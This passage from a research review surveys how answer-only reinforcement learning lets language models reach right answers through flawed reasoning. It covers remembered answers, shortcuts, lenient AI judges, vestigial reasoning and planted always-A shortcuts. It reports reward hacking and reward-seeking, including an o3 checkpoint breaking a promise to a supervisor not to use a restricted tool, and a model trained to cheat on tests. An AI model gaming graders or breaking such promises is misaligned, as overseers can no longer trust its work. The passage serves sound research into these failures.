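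Blind guessing can't explain this, because answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 64 random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. The model's guesses also suit the problem. For example, when the answer was 809, they included 807, 808 and 810. Mang and colleagues think the model probably memorised many answers during pretraining and can jump to one when its derivation fails, but they accept that their evidence is only a correlation.

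A correct immediate answer isn't necessarily a remembered one, because a model can do some calculation without writing it down. The gap between 83% and 63% could also be partly chance, since the annotators found only 21 Miracle Steps. A useful comparison would be the rate for problems that the model solved soundly. If that were also around 83%, the test would show only that the model makes good guesses on problems it can solve.

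If the explanation is right, the written reasoning in Miracle Steps didn't produce the answer, so correcting that reasoning would not have changed what the model did.

### How these flaws compare with students' bugs

Numerical coincidences most closely resemble the bugs in the catalogues of students' errors. A student could easily adopt the rule of cancelling matching digits, which works on 16/64 but turns 16/62 into 1/2 instead of 8/31. Neglected preconditions are similar. Dividing by x is safe unless x can be 0, just as borrowing from the leftmost digit is safe when a subtraction has only two columns. A student who divides both sides of x² = 2x by x finds the solution 2 but loses the solution 0.

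Answer recall has no close counterpart in the subtraction catalogues. Max, the student who subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in every column, had not memorised the answer to 437 - 284. The nearest equivalent is a student who has seen the answer key. Missing justification isn't in the catalogues either, because nobody asked the children to prove that their method worked.

The evidence for a bug is also stronger, because Brown and VanLehn accepted one only if it reproduced a student's answers to a whole test. Mang and colleagues classified solutions one at a time, so a numerical coincidence in their count could be a rule the model uses regularly or a one-time slip. Telling which would require testing the model on more problems, with numbers chosen so that the same mistake gives a wrong answer.

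### Misread pictures

Correct answers with flawed reasoning also occur outside mathematics. In the magnet problem from *ContextRL*, the model had to decide which of two pairs of magnets has the stronger force between its members. It correctly chose the second pair, on the grounds that it includes a larger magnet, but mistook repulsion for attraction.

The misreading did not affect the answer because the question concerns only the strength of the force, not its direction. A question about whether the magnets would move together or apart would expose the mistake.

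In another example, the model correctly answered that there were four horses in a field, but it had missed one horse and invented another. Many coincidentally correct numerical answers result from errors that cancel out in this way.

*ContextRL* reports that about 20,600 of some 230,000 attempts in one pass through its training questions had a correct answer but flawed reasoning. That is 8.9% of all attempts and roughly 15% of those with correct answers.

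### Leading models in 2025

Mang and colleagues gave four stronger models 32 questions to see whether they had the same problem, and people checked the solutions. GPT-5 had flawed reasoning in 4 of its 29 correct answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8 of 27, Claude Sonnet 4 in 11 of 26 and o4-mini in 12 of 25.

The researchers chose questions that their small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. Flawed solutions are more likely on such questions, so these are not general error rates. Each model answered each question only once. The annotators sometimes couldn't tell whether o4-mini's working was valid because it was so brief, which may have raised its rate.

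Some of the flaws were only gaps in rigour. One question asks for the last digit of the total of row 2023 in a triangle of numbers. Gemini and Claude noticed that the totals of rows 1 and 21 end in the same digit and assumed, without proving it, that the pattern repeats. They applied the pattern correctly, and it does repeat, because the total of row n is 2ⁿ - n, whose last digit repeats every 20 rows.

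### Models released in 2026

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) is the newest large audit, covering 3,528 solutions by eleven models to problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The problems come from competitions and from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by specialists. A panel of AI judges looked for what the researchers call "solution hacking", in which a model replaces the step that a problem is meant to test with a search, a guess or a remembered result.

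| Model | Correct answers | Share of correct answers judged to use a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 28.8% |
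| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% |

The two weakest models relied on shortcuts most. Among the other nine, accuracy doesn't predict the share of shortcuts well. For example, GPT-5.2 got far fewer answers right than GPT-5.5, but its share was slightly lower.

Some shortcuts are clearly unsound reasoning. When one model got stuck deriving the shape of a hanging elastic rope, it recalled that the answer was a parabola and wrote "I've seen this". But the definition of a shortcut also includes valid methods that the question's author didn't intend. One problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes that multiply to make it. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby numbers and found six primes with the right product. A number has only one set of prime factors, so these primes had to be the answer. This method would work on any similar problem, so an answer-only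 reward does no harm by reinforcing it.

Shortcuts were much more common on harder problems. Counting both right and wrong answers, the judges found them in 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% for competition problems and 37.4% for Humanity's Last Exam. The form of the answer may also matter, since the rate was only 16% on a set of hard physics problems whose answers are formulas, which are difficult to guess and check. The low rate on easy problems helps reconcile these results with those from Eedi, where the questions were much simpler and 2.6% of students' correct answers had flawed reasoning.

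Ren and colleagues then tested whether the models could have solved the problems with a sound method. They told three models to name their method in advance and to decline the problem if any key step was a guess. Shortcuts fell from 22.3% of solutions to 6.9%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. The share of solutions that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell slightly, from 34.7% to 31.3%. If the models had known a sound method but preferred the shortcut, this share should have risen. It did rise on competition mathematics, from 51.9% to 56.2%, when the researchers asked for proof that the answer was the only possible one. So when models take a shortcut, they seem to know a sound method for some competition problems, but rarely for the hardest problems.

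The finding that no correct IMO answer had sound reasoning no longer reflects what models can do. *AutoFyn Technical Report* states that Claude Fable 5 completed the 2026 contest under a grading rule that gave no marks if a key step lacked proof.

Three past IMO medallists reviewed the grading for *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026). In *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and the open model Kimi-K3, each working in a system of several AI agents, solved all six problems with proofs that the proof-checking program Lean accepted. In the table above, 11% of Kimi-K3's correct answers used shortcuts. A model may still take shortcuts when only the answer is graded, even if it can write a complete proof when the task requires one.

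### How far to trust AI judges

People can read only a few hundred solutions, so the larger audits depend on AI judges. These judges are weakest at grading solutions that reach the right answer through invalid reasoning. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) tested models on grading reasoning from 0 to 3. When the reasoning was invalid but the answer was right, Claude Fable 5 gave full marks in 16.6% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 21.1%, GPT-5 in 48.4% and o1 in 74.8%. When the answer was also wrong, no model gave full marks in more than 2.6% of cases. AI graders of students' explanations showed the same weakness. Part of the gap may arise because errors that lead to a wrong answer tend to be larger and easier to spot.

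A full reference solution helps a judge spot flawed reasoning much more than the correct answer alone does. *ContextRL* tested two judges on about 30,000 responses that had correct answers but flawed reasoning. Without any reference, the smaller judge caught 46% of them and the larger caught 51%. Giving the judges the correct final answer raised these figures only to 50% and 55%, but giving them a full reference solution raised both to 82%. Even 82% may be too high, because the test used only flaws that two AI judges had already agreed on.

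Judges can also be too strict. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with human annotators on 859 correct solutions from two small models. Gemini missed only 9 of the 304 solutions that the annotators considered flawed, but it wrongly flagged 93 of the other 555. It therefore flagged 45% of the solutions, while the annotators flagged 35%. Mang and colleagues describe Gemini as making very few spurious accusations, but almost a quarter of its accusations were wrong. Gemini was instructed to look for "imprecise points" as well as errors, which may explain its strictness.

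For the 2026 audit, Ren and colleagues checked their panel of judges against specialists with PhDs, who labelled 300 solutions without knowing the judges' verdicts. The panel caught 61% of the shortcuts that the specialists found and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. One AI solution included the claim that an exhaustive check had shown a number to be prime. An AI judge accepted the claim, but a specialist did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1867.

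The researchers conclude that their figures are lower bounds because the panel missed shortcuts at a higher rate than it wrongly flagged clean solutions. That doesn't follow when shortcuts are rare. If 10 solutions in 100 used a shortcut, a panel with these error rates would catch about 6 and wrongly flag about 15, for a total of 21. A separate correction, which adjusted an earlier judge's results for the deliberately high number of suspicious solutions in the specialists' sample, supports the researchers better. It raised the estimated rate for three models in mathematics from 31% to about 37%. But it covers right and wrong answers together, so the true share among correct answers remains uncertain.

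### Whether training caused the flaws

Guo and colleagues say their results strongly suggest that answer-only rewards encourage shortcuts. But they audited the models only after training, so the same flaws could have been there before. In explaining Miracle Steps, Mang and colleagues trace the remembered answers to pretraining. If they are right, the answers don't come from the reward, though it may strengthen the model's habit of jumping to them.

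A high share of correct answers can also come from flawed solutions even if training has never favoured guessing. If a model solves a very hard problem soundly in 1% of attempts and guesses the right answer in another 5%, five out of six of its correct answers are guesses. This may partly explain why flaws are so common in solutions that reach correct answers to IMO problems.

Comparing versions of a commercial model can't isolate the effect of answer-only rewards, because developers change much more than the reward between versions. Ren and colleagues found shortcuts in 49.5% of GPT-5.1's solutions and 37.0% of GPT-5.4's. For Claude Opus, the share fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in 4.8. The researchers present the link between shortcuts and answer-only rewards as a conjecture and suggest a controlled training experiment to test it.

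## Comparisons of models before and after answer-only training

Researchers can better judge which of a model's flaws came from answer-only rewards by giving the same questions to the model before and after training, and to copies saved during training (checkpoints). An audit of the finished model alone can't show this. In these comparisons, sound reasoning becomes more common on competition mathematics. On many puzzles, though, the written reasoning matters less after training, and some flawed reasoning survives even in a model that gets nearly every training question right.

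### Counting only sound solutions

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version that other researchers had trained with answer-only rewards on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts has the right final answer. The trained model does much better on a single attempt, but the base model catches up as k grows and can overtake it.

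Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the base model's late successes were luck. In 1,024 attempts, even blind guessing would hit the right AIME answer about 64% of the time. They therefore introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the final answer and the chain of thought are correct. If a model makes G attempts at a question and D of them pass both checks, then

CoT-Pass@K = 1 - C(G - D, K) / C(G, K)

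where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K things from n. This is the chance that K attempts picked at random from the G include at least one of the D. Suppose that 4 of 10 attempts have the right answer but only 1 of those has sound reasoning. Pass@5 is then 98%, while CoT-Pass@5 is 50%.

On AIME 2024 and 2025, the trained model scored higher than the base model on CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024. The gap was wider on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the base model can't have memorised their solutions. On MATH-500 and AMC23, two other sets of mathematics problems, the gap was much smaller. Wen and colleagues suggest that those problems were easy enough for the base model to solve with enough tries, or that it had seen them before. On Minerva, which includes many physics questions, the trained model showed no improvement. Its training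 had covered only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

For programming, the researchers used ordinary pass@k, because a program has to run correctly and is hard to guess. AceReason-Nemotron-7B, another model trained with RLVR, outperformed its starting model on most versions of the LiveCodeBench programming test.

The mathematics results depend on a small open AI model that judged the reasoning. Wen and colleagues checked by hand some cases in which a model occasionally reached the right answer but the judge rejected all its reasoning. This tests whether the judge is too strict with lucky answers, but not whether it is too lenient with the trained model. Wen and colleagues accept that the trained model may have learned to write reasoning in which this particular judge finds no error.

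The researchers also ran a test that relies less on the judge. They trained fresh copies of the base model to imitate solutions from different stages of the training. Copies that imitated later solutions did better on AIME, and copies that imitated the final model's solutions roughly matched its score on single attempts. Later solutions were therefore better training data, regardless of the judge's ratings. The same trend appeared when the copies imitated only solutions that the judge had marked as flawed. Many of those flaws may have been minor, or the judge may have been wrong about them.

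### Better, but not fixed

Wen and colleagues also repeated the training and tracked the questions that the model learned to answer correctly almost every time. As its answers improved, the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose too. But after about 400 steps, when nearly every answer was right, still only about 70% of the correct answers to the median question had sound reasoning.

Training at first favoured sound reasoning. Later it could do little to remove the flawed reasoning that remained, because a group in which every answer is correct produces no training signal.

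Whether flawed-but-correct answers became more common is a separate matter, and depends on how accurate the model was at the start. Here is an invented example that ends with the 70% figure:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, as a share of all attempts | 40% | 100% |
| Sound reasoning, as a share of correct answers | 50% | 70% |
| Correct answers with sound reasoning, as a share of all attempts | 20% | 70% |
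| Correct answers with flawed reasoning, as a share of all attempts | 20% | 30% |

In this example, a correct answer is more likely to come from sound reasoning after training, but the model also produces more correct answers through flawed reasoning. Some of these may replace attempts that previously reached wrong answers. A judge that only passes or fails each solution can't show whether training made the model use any particular wrong rule more often.

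The true share of flawed solutions may also be lower than 30%. In Mang and colleagues' comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro was stricter than human annotators. An equally strict judge would flag 30% of solutions if only about one in six were flawed.

### Does the model use what it writes?

Yu and colleagues studied how a model's written reasoning relates to its answer. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on 40 kinds of puzzle from the ReasoningGym collection, and took two measurements before and after training.

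*Causal importance of reasoning* measures how much the answer depends on the written reasoning. The test cuts the chain of thought short and compares how likely the model is to give its original answer with the shortened chain and with the full one. The score is the average Jensen-Shannon divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the shortened and full versions. A score near zero means that the model's answer was almost fully determined before it wrote anything.

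*Sufficiency of reasoning* measures whether a reader could recover the answer from the reasoning. The researchers delete the answer from the chain of thought and give the rest to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. The chain scores 1 if the second model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise.

Neither score measures whether the reasoning is valid. A student who explained the "make it negative" rule while working out (-8) - (-5) would score well on both, because the student's answer depends on the rule and a reader could easily get -3 from the explanation.

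Importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Tasks that began with low scores usually ended with low scores. Both measures reliably improved only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. On a geometry task, for example, the trained model wrote out the equations of lines and calculated where they crossed. On a task of rotating, flipping and cropping grids of numbers, the model's accuracy could improve while its reasoning shrank to a general plan with no intermediate grids.

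Yu and colleagues suspected that the model was solving some puzzles without using its written reasoning, so they trained another copy to answer immediately. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, this copy did about 5 points better on average than the copy that reasoned first. On the other tasks, it did 18 points worse. Answer-only training had therefore taught the model to solve some puzzles in a way that its chain of thought doesn't describe.

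### Two remedies

The first remedy was to show the model good reasoning before reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks with scores close to zero and had a stronger model, o3-mini, explain solutions as if to a student. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate the explanations but not the final answers, then trained it with the usual answer-only rewards.

| Explanations imitated first | Importance at the end | Sufficiency at the end |
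|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without explanations to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. The reward was the same in every case, so a model's abilities at the start of training affect whether an answer-only reward leads it to write useful reasoning.

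The second remedy was to add one of the two scores to the reward. Rewarding either score generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same as with answer-only rewards. A model could inflate its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers also used a stricter version of the score that deletes restatements of the question. The gains remained. The extra reward did not reliably improve accuracy on tasks where the model started near zero.

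These remedies make it easier to inspect the reasoning for a wrong rule, but they don't penalise the rule. A model that clearly explains the rule "make it negative" and then follows it would earn the full extra reward.

### Vestigial reasoning

A model may keep writing text that it doesn't use. The essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* compares such text to vestigial organs, which remain in an animal's body after they have lost their function. Training reinforces everything in a successful attempt, including sentences that didn't help produce the answer. If the model later learns to find the answer without writing, the old sentences don't lower its reward, so training puts no particular pressure on the model to drop them.

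In the essay's main example, a model that decides on loan applications was rewarded for decisions that matched a hidden rule, such as approving Canadians and rejecting Americans. After training, its decisions matched the rule 99.5% of the time when it reasoned first. Andy Arditi, who ran the experiment, then made the model decide without reasoning first. Its decisions still matched the rule 73.6% of the time with the original instructions, and 81.3% of the time when the instructions no longer asked for reasoning.

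The essay concludes that the reasoning was mostly vestigial and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. But the written reasoning may have helped the model match the rule. If half the applications should be approved, a coin toss would match the rule 50% of the time, so the model lost between a third and half of its advantage over chance.

*Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (Singh, Singha and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages in models trained on a specific task. The models first fail without reasoning, then reason but still fail, then reason and succeed, and finally solve the task without writing out their reasoning. *Backtracking is Decorative* examines moments when a model interrupts itself with "Wait" or "Actually" and tries something else. Removing the internal signal behind these interruptions roughly halved their number but did not change how often models from several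 families got the right answer.

One objection is that developers could remove useless text by penalising length. According to the essay, this might work, but it could also encourage a model to pack hidden meaning into fewer words. In the loan example, the penalty might leave no reasoning for a reader to inspect.

A model's written reasoning can be sound even if the model doesn't use it to reach its answer. The loan model might write a sensible analysis of an applicant's finances but actually decide by checking the applicant's nationality. A judge who read only the analysis would pass it. A model can also work out an answer soundly without writing and then add a poor explanation. The rise in sound reasoning that Wen and colleagues found could therefore mean better procedures, better explanations or both. Researchers can tell the difference by using discriminating items, on which the written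 method and the suspected hidden one give different answers.

### When the reasoning becomes harder to read

Training can also make reasoning harder to judge by changing its language. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Koller (2026) studied the seemingly nonsensical wording in some models' chains of thought. He proved that the pressure to earn reward doesn't limit this drift in language, but that training a model to imitate examples does. In his experiments, the drift arose specifically on new kinds of reasoning task, where researchers couldn't get the base model to produce the desired behaviour.

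This seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' finding that reasoning became clearer on the tasks with the largest gains. But they chose puzzles that the model could already sometimes solve, so their largest gains came on tasks within its ability. Koller also proves that developers can't limit the drift without limiting the expected reward, whereas Yu and colleagues rewarded readable reasoning without reducing accuracy. The choice of tasks may explain this difference too.

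Wen and colleagues suspected that the mixed languages in R1-Zero's solutions came from flaws that training had reinforced. Koller's result suggests another explanation, which is that odd wording may be a sign that a model is learning something new.

### Does training teach new methods?

Yue and colleagues (2025) drew wide attention to the base models' success on pass@k by finding it in several open models. They proposed that the base model already contains every correct line of reasoning, and that reinforcement learning only makes some lines more likely while causing the model to lose others. If they are right, answer-only training selects among sound and flawed procedures from pretraining and rarely creates new ones of either kind.

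Their comparison left out models that had already learned to reason at length before reinforcement learning. Shan Yang took up that case in *What Outcome RL Buys*, comparing 20 released models with their starting models on mathematics and physics. Each model had a limited budget of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attempt that ran out of tokens before answering scored zero. Yang divided each change in accuracy into three parts:

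- *Finishing* is the change that comes from answering within the budget more or less often.
- *Reliability* is the change that comes from being right more or less often once an attempt is finished.
- *Reach* is what the trained model scores on problems that its starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus what the starting model scores in the reverse case.

Leaving reach aside, suppose the starting model finishes 60% of its attempts and gets half of those right, for an accuracy of 30%. The trained model finishes 90% and gets 60% of those right, for an accuracy of 54%. Finishing more attempts accounts for (0.90 - 0.60) × 0.60, or 18 points of the 24-point gain. Higher reliability accounts for 0.60 × (0.60 - 0.50), or 6 points.

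With budgets of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the budget accounted for 82% of the change. Much of this gain disappeared when the starting models were given larger budgets. On physics problems where training had helped at 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%, but the starting models scored 80% with 64,000 tokens.

Yang also tested each model at the limit that its developers had used in training. These are the average changes in physics, in percentage points:

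| Models | Finishing | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 whose starting model often ran out of tokens | +7.8 | +0.2 |
| 16 whose starting model nearly always finished | +0.2 | +3.2 |
| All 20 | +1.7 | +2.6 |

Reach averaged 0.3 points across the 20 models and never exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets Yang used.

Yang then examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had seemed able to solve, and 5 still fit that description afterward. Yang gave the starting model 56 more attempts at 121 of the problems, and it solved 87. Another 22 no longer fit the description when both models tried again, and for 9 the models' answers differed only in how they were written, which left 3. The other 2 came from the remaining 23 problems.

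Yang had AI readers examine 40 problems that the starting model sometimes got right and the trained model got right more often, to find out why reliability had improved. On 12 problems, only the form or grading of the answer differed. On the rest, the readers identified 26 steps that separated a right solution from a wrong one, and found all 26 in the starting model's attempts. In 17 cases, the starting model had written the step in a wrong solution but failed to carry it through. Much of the improvement therefore came from more consistent use of steps the starting model could already produce.

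Yang counted right answers but did not check whether whole solutions were sound. The rise in reliability is good if the steps are sound, but reliability would rise in the same way if a model applied a wrong rule to coincidence items more consistently.

The definition of reach is also strict, because it excludes any problem on which the starting model ran out of tokens even once. Including those problems would raise reach to 6.7 points for a model called ProRL v2. That model had trained for 3,000 steps and accounted for two of the five genuine wins, so models may learn more from much longer training.

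### Why the studies disagree

Wen and colleagues conclude that answer-only training extends what a model can solve, while Yang finds that it rarely does. Part of the disagreement comes from their starting models. Wen and colleagues began with a base model that had not yet learned to reason at length. Yang's models had already learned this from stronger models, so they had less to gain from the training.

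The two studies also measure different things. Wen and colleagues count an answer only if the reasoning behind it is sound, while Yang counts any right answer. The starting model may have been lucky on some of the 87 problems that it solved with extra attempts, and CoT-Pass@K is meant to exclude lucky answers.

But a gap in CoT-Pass@K doesn't prove that the base model lacks a sound method, because the model may use that method too rarely for it to appear in the samples. If the base model solves a problem soundly once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 1,024 attempts. If it does so once in 10,000, the chance is only 10%. Yue and colleagues would call an improvement on such a problem a change in how often the model uses a method it already has, and Wen and colleagues would call it an extension of what the model can do.

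A model earns no reward on a problem until it solves it, so improvement on problems it almost never solves has to come mainly from training on other problems. Yang found little sign of such transfer in a small training run on an 8-billion-parameter model. Repeated training on 60 hard physics problems raised the model's success on them from 10% to 28%, but did not help on other hard problems. The run lasted at most 60 updates, so it is weak evidence about training on the scale of R1-Zero's.

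Yu and colleagues' results look less favourable than Wen and colleagues' because the tasks differed. A model can learn to do some grid puzzles without writing anything down, but written steps are more useful on a long competition problem. Yu and colleagues also measured how much the model used its written steps and how clear they were, both of which can fall while the procedure stays equally sound.

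Because of these differences, no single conclusion about amplification is possible. The clearest evidence that training preserves flawed reasoning comes from Wen and colleagues' training questions, where such reasoning remained after the reward had stopped discouraging it.

### Aiming at the grader

A model could also learn a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). A reward-seeking model represents its grader in some way, and its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. Earning high rewards is not enough to make a model reward-seeking in this sense.

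When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that is trying to do what they want, so every such task is a coincidence item. More varied questions would expose a wrong subtraction rule, but they might not expose reward-seeking, because the model can adapt to whatever each new grader rewards.

To separate the two, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers, in which the grader rewards something different from what the developers want. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the "grader gap" as the difference in how often a behaviour appears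 between the copy that learned the grader rewards it and the copy that learned the grader does not. The researchers taught these claims through training because a model may distrust a claim in its instructions or recognise it as a test.

They applied the method to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but can't finish the task without it.

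| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. The early checkpoint's results are harder to interpret because both sets of documents made it break fewer promises than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made honesty more prominent to the model.

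The trend was similar for harmless preferences, such as which of two ways to write a loop in a program. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the late checkpoints followed the grader's preference more than the early ones did. When the documents described conflicting preferences between users and developers and did not mention the grader, the results changed much less between early and late checkpoints, so the models had not simply become more obedient to any authority.

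The method also worked on models with known habits. After Redwood Research trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on programming tests, the model's average grader gap on one coding preference rose from 33 to 86 points. A second model, which had learned cheating less thoroughly, changed much less.

In the o3 results, reward-seeking increased over one training run. The researchers had no matching run with a different kind of reward, so the results don't show that checking only answers caused the increase. A model could also learn to please a grader that reads its reasoning.

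### A different result in Olmo 3

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after RLVR. The effect did not appear. This was a training-course project, much smaller than the original study, but its code, invented documents and results are public.

The two results are compatible if reward-seeking depends on the training run. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to suggest one way this could happen. A habit that earns reward on only one kind of task gains little from training on other kinds, while thinking about what the grader wants can help on all of them. More varied training therefore makes reward-seeking more likely to become dominant, even if the AI system rarely does it at first. If o3's training was more varied than Olmo 3's, that could explain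 the difference, but neither experiment tested this.

RLVR did change how often Olmo 3 models write that they may be taking a test. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* found that such remarks were rare during pretraining, became more common when the models learned from examples, became much less common when they learned from preferences, and increased again during RLVR. Their frequency roughly doubled between two versions that differed only in about three extra weeks of RLVR.

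A model can suspect that it is being tested and still ignore what the grader wants, a distinction Højmark and colleagues also make. Training could therefore make Olmo 3 mention tests more often without making its behaviour depend on the grader. To test whether varied training makes the difference, researchers could apply the same invented documents to two training runs that start from the same model and differ only in the range of tasks they reward.

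## Experiments that plant a shortcut or corrupt the reward

Comparing a model before and after training shows what changed, but rarely which feature of the training caused the change. To test a suspected cause, researchers can plant a shortcut in the training questions or corrupt the reward, and train another copy of the model without the defect for comparison. In these experiments, many models learn a shortcut that always earns the reward. Some keep using it on other subjects even after further training on the original subject. Some models improve even when the reward is random, so a higher score doesn't prove that the reward taught them anything.

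### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known early experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They could still get past the obstacles and enemies, but they had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward in training as going for the coin. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation: a system keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

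An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

Agents became much better at pursuing the coin when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in new levels. Running right and seeking the coin involve the same obstacles, so both strategies fail about equally often on ordinary levels, and a few unusual levels can determine which one the agent learns. In the tipping-point calculation, it takes more counterexamples for training to favour the sound procedure over a wrong rule, because the sound procedure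 sometimes makes mistakes where the rule doesn't.

Counterexamples didn't always work so quickly. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. The agents still relied on location when the cheese's position varied within a small area around the corner, and stopped only when that area was quite large.

### When the answer is always A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, planted a similar shortcut for language models. They turned word problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics, into multiple-choice questions with four options, where the wrong options reflected common mistakes. They made two versions of the 1,266 training questions, identical except that the correct answer was always option A in the first and varied in position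 in the second. Every answer marked correct was correct in both versions. Every question in the first version is therefore a coincidence item for the rule "choose A".

The researchers used GRPO to train ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with three random seeds. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with shuffled answer positions. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and it chose A on 94% of questions, up from 26%. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 67% when trained on shuffled questions. When trained on the always-A version, it scored 26% and chose A 99% of the time.

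The larger Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, mostly did not adopt the shortcut. This may be because a model that already answers nearly every question correctly has little to gain from switching to A. Llama 3.1-8B still got 18% of the questions wrong without the shortcut, so it had more to gain from a rule that always worked in training. Mishra and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their results show that size alone doesn't protect a model.

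### Right working, wrong letter

Some models worked out the correct number and still chose option A. In one problem, juice box A costs $4, box B costs $5 more than A, and box C costs $7 more than A. The question is how much more C costs than B. Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated $9 for B, $11 for C and a difference of $2, which was option D, but then answered option A, which was $3.

Mishra and colleagues call this reasoning-answer decoupling and measure it in two ways. A simple program checked whether the last number in the reasoning was correct but the chosen option was wrong. An AI judge, GPT-4.1-mini, decided whether the reasoning as a whole supported the correct solution. The table gives the program's figure first and the judge's second, as shares of all test questions. "Recovered" models were trained for 200 more steps on shuffled questions.

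| Model | Trained on shuffled questions | Trained on always-A questions | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2% / 11.4% | 28.6% / 42.7% | 17.8% / 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% / 5.7% | 19.3% / 65.9% | 0.0% / 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2% / 2.5% | 1.7% / 5.4% | 0.0% / 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.5% / 2.2% | 15.6% / 29.1% | 1.2% / 11.1% |

A model that always chooses A gets about a quarter of shuffled questions right, so decoupling can't go much above 75%. By the judge's count, Qwen2.5-3B therefore reasoned correctly on most of the questions it got wrong. The program's count is much lower, perhaps partly because the program misses reasoning that reaches the right number and then mentions another. The judge may also overcount. It found decoupling in 31% of answers from a small Gemma model trained on shuffled questions, compared with the program's 6%.

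The same behaviour would have gone unnoticed during training. If the correct answer had been at A, the juice-box solution would have had sound working and the right letter, so even a grader that read every step would have approved it. Unlike most flawed-but-correct answers, it would have had no fault in its text, only in how the model chose the letter.

The order of training may have encouraged this separation. The models first learned to answer with only a letter, then to give the letter followed by reasoning, and finally to reason before answering. In the first two stages, the written reasoning could not have influenced the choice. A small model can't do much arithmetic without writing it down, so its alternative to always choosing A was close to guessing. Models trained on shuffled questions went through the same stages and showed little decoupling by the program's count, so the stages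 alone don't cause it. But the researchers didn't train any models on always-A questions with the reasoning first throughout, and such models might have been less likely to adopt the shortcut.

Other planted shortcuts have done more damage to models' reasoning. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) describes models trained with GRPO, either on questions containing hidden hints or with a biased reward. The models learned to exploit the hints or the bias and lost their ability to reason through the problems.

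### Can further training remove the shortcut?

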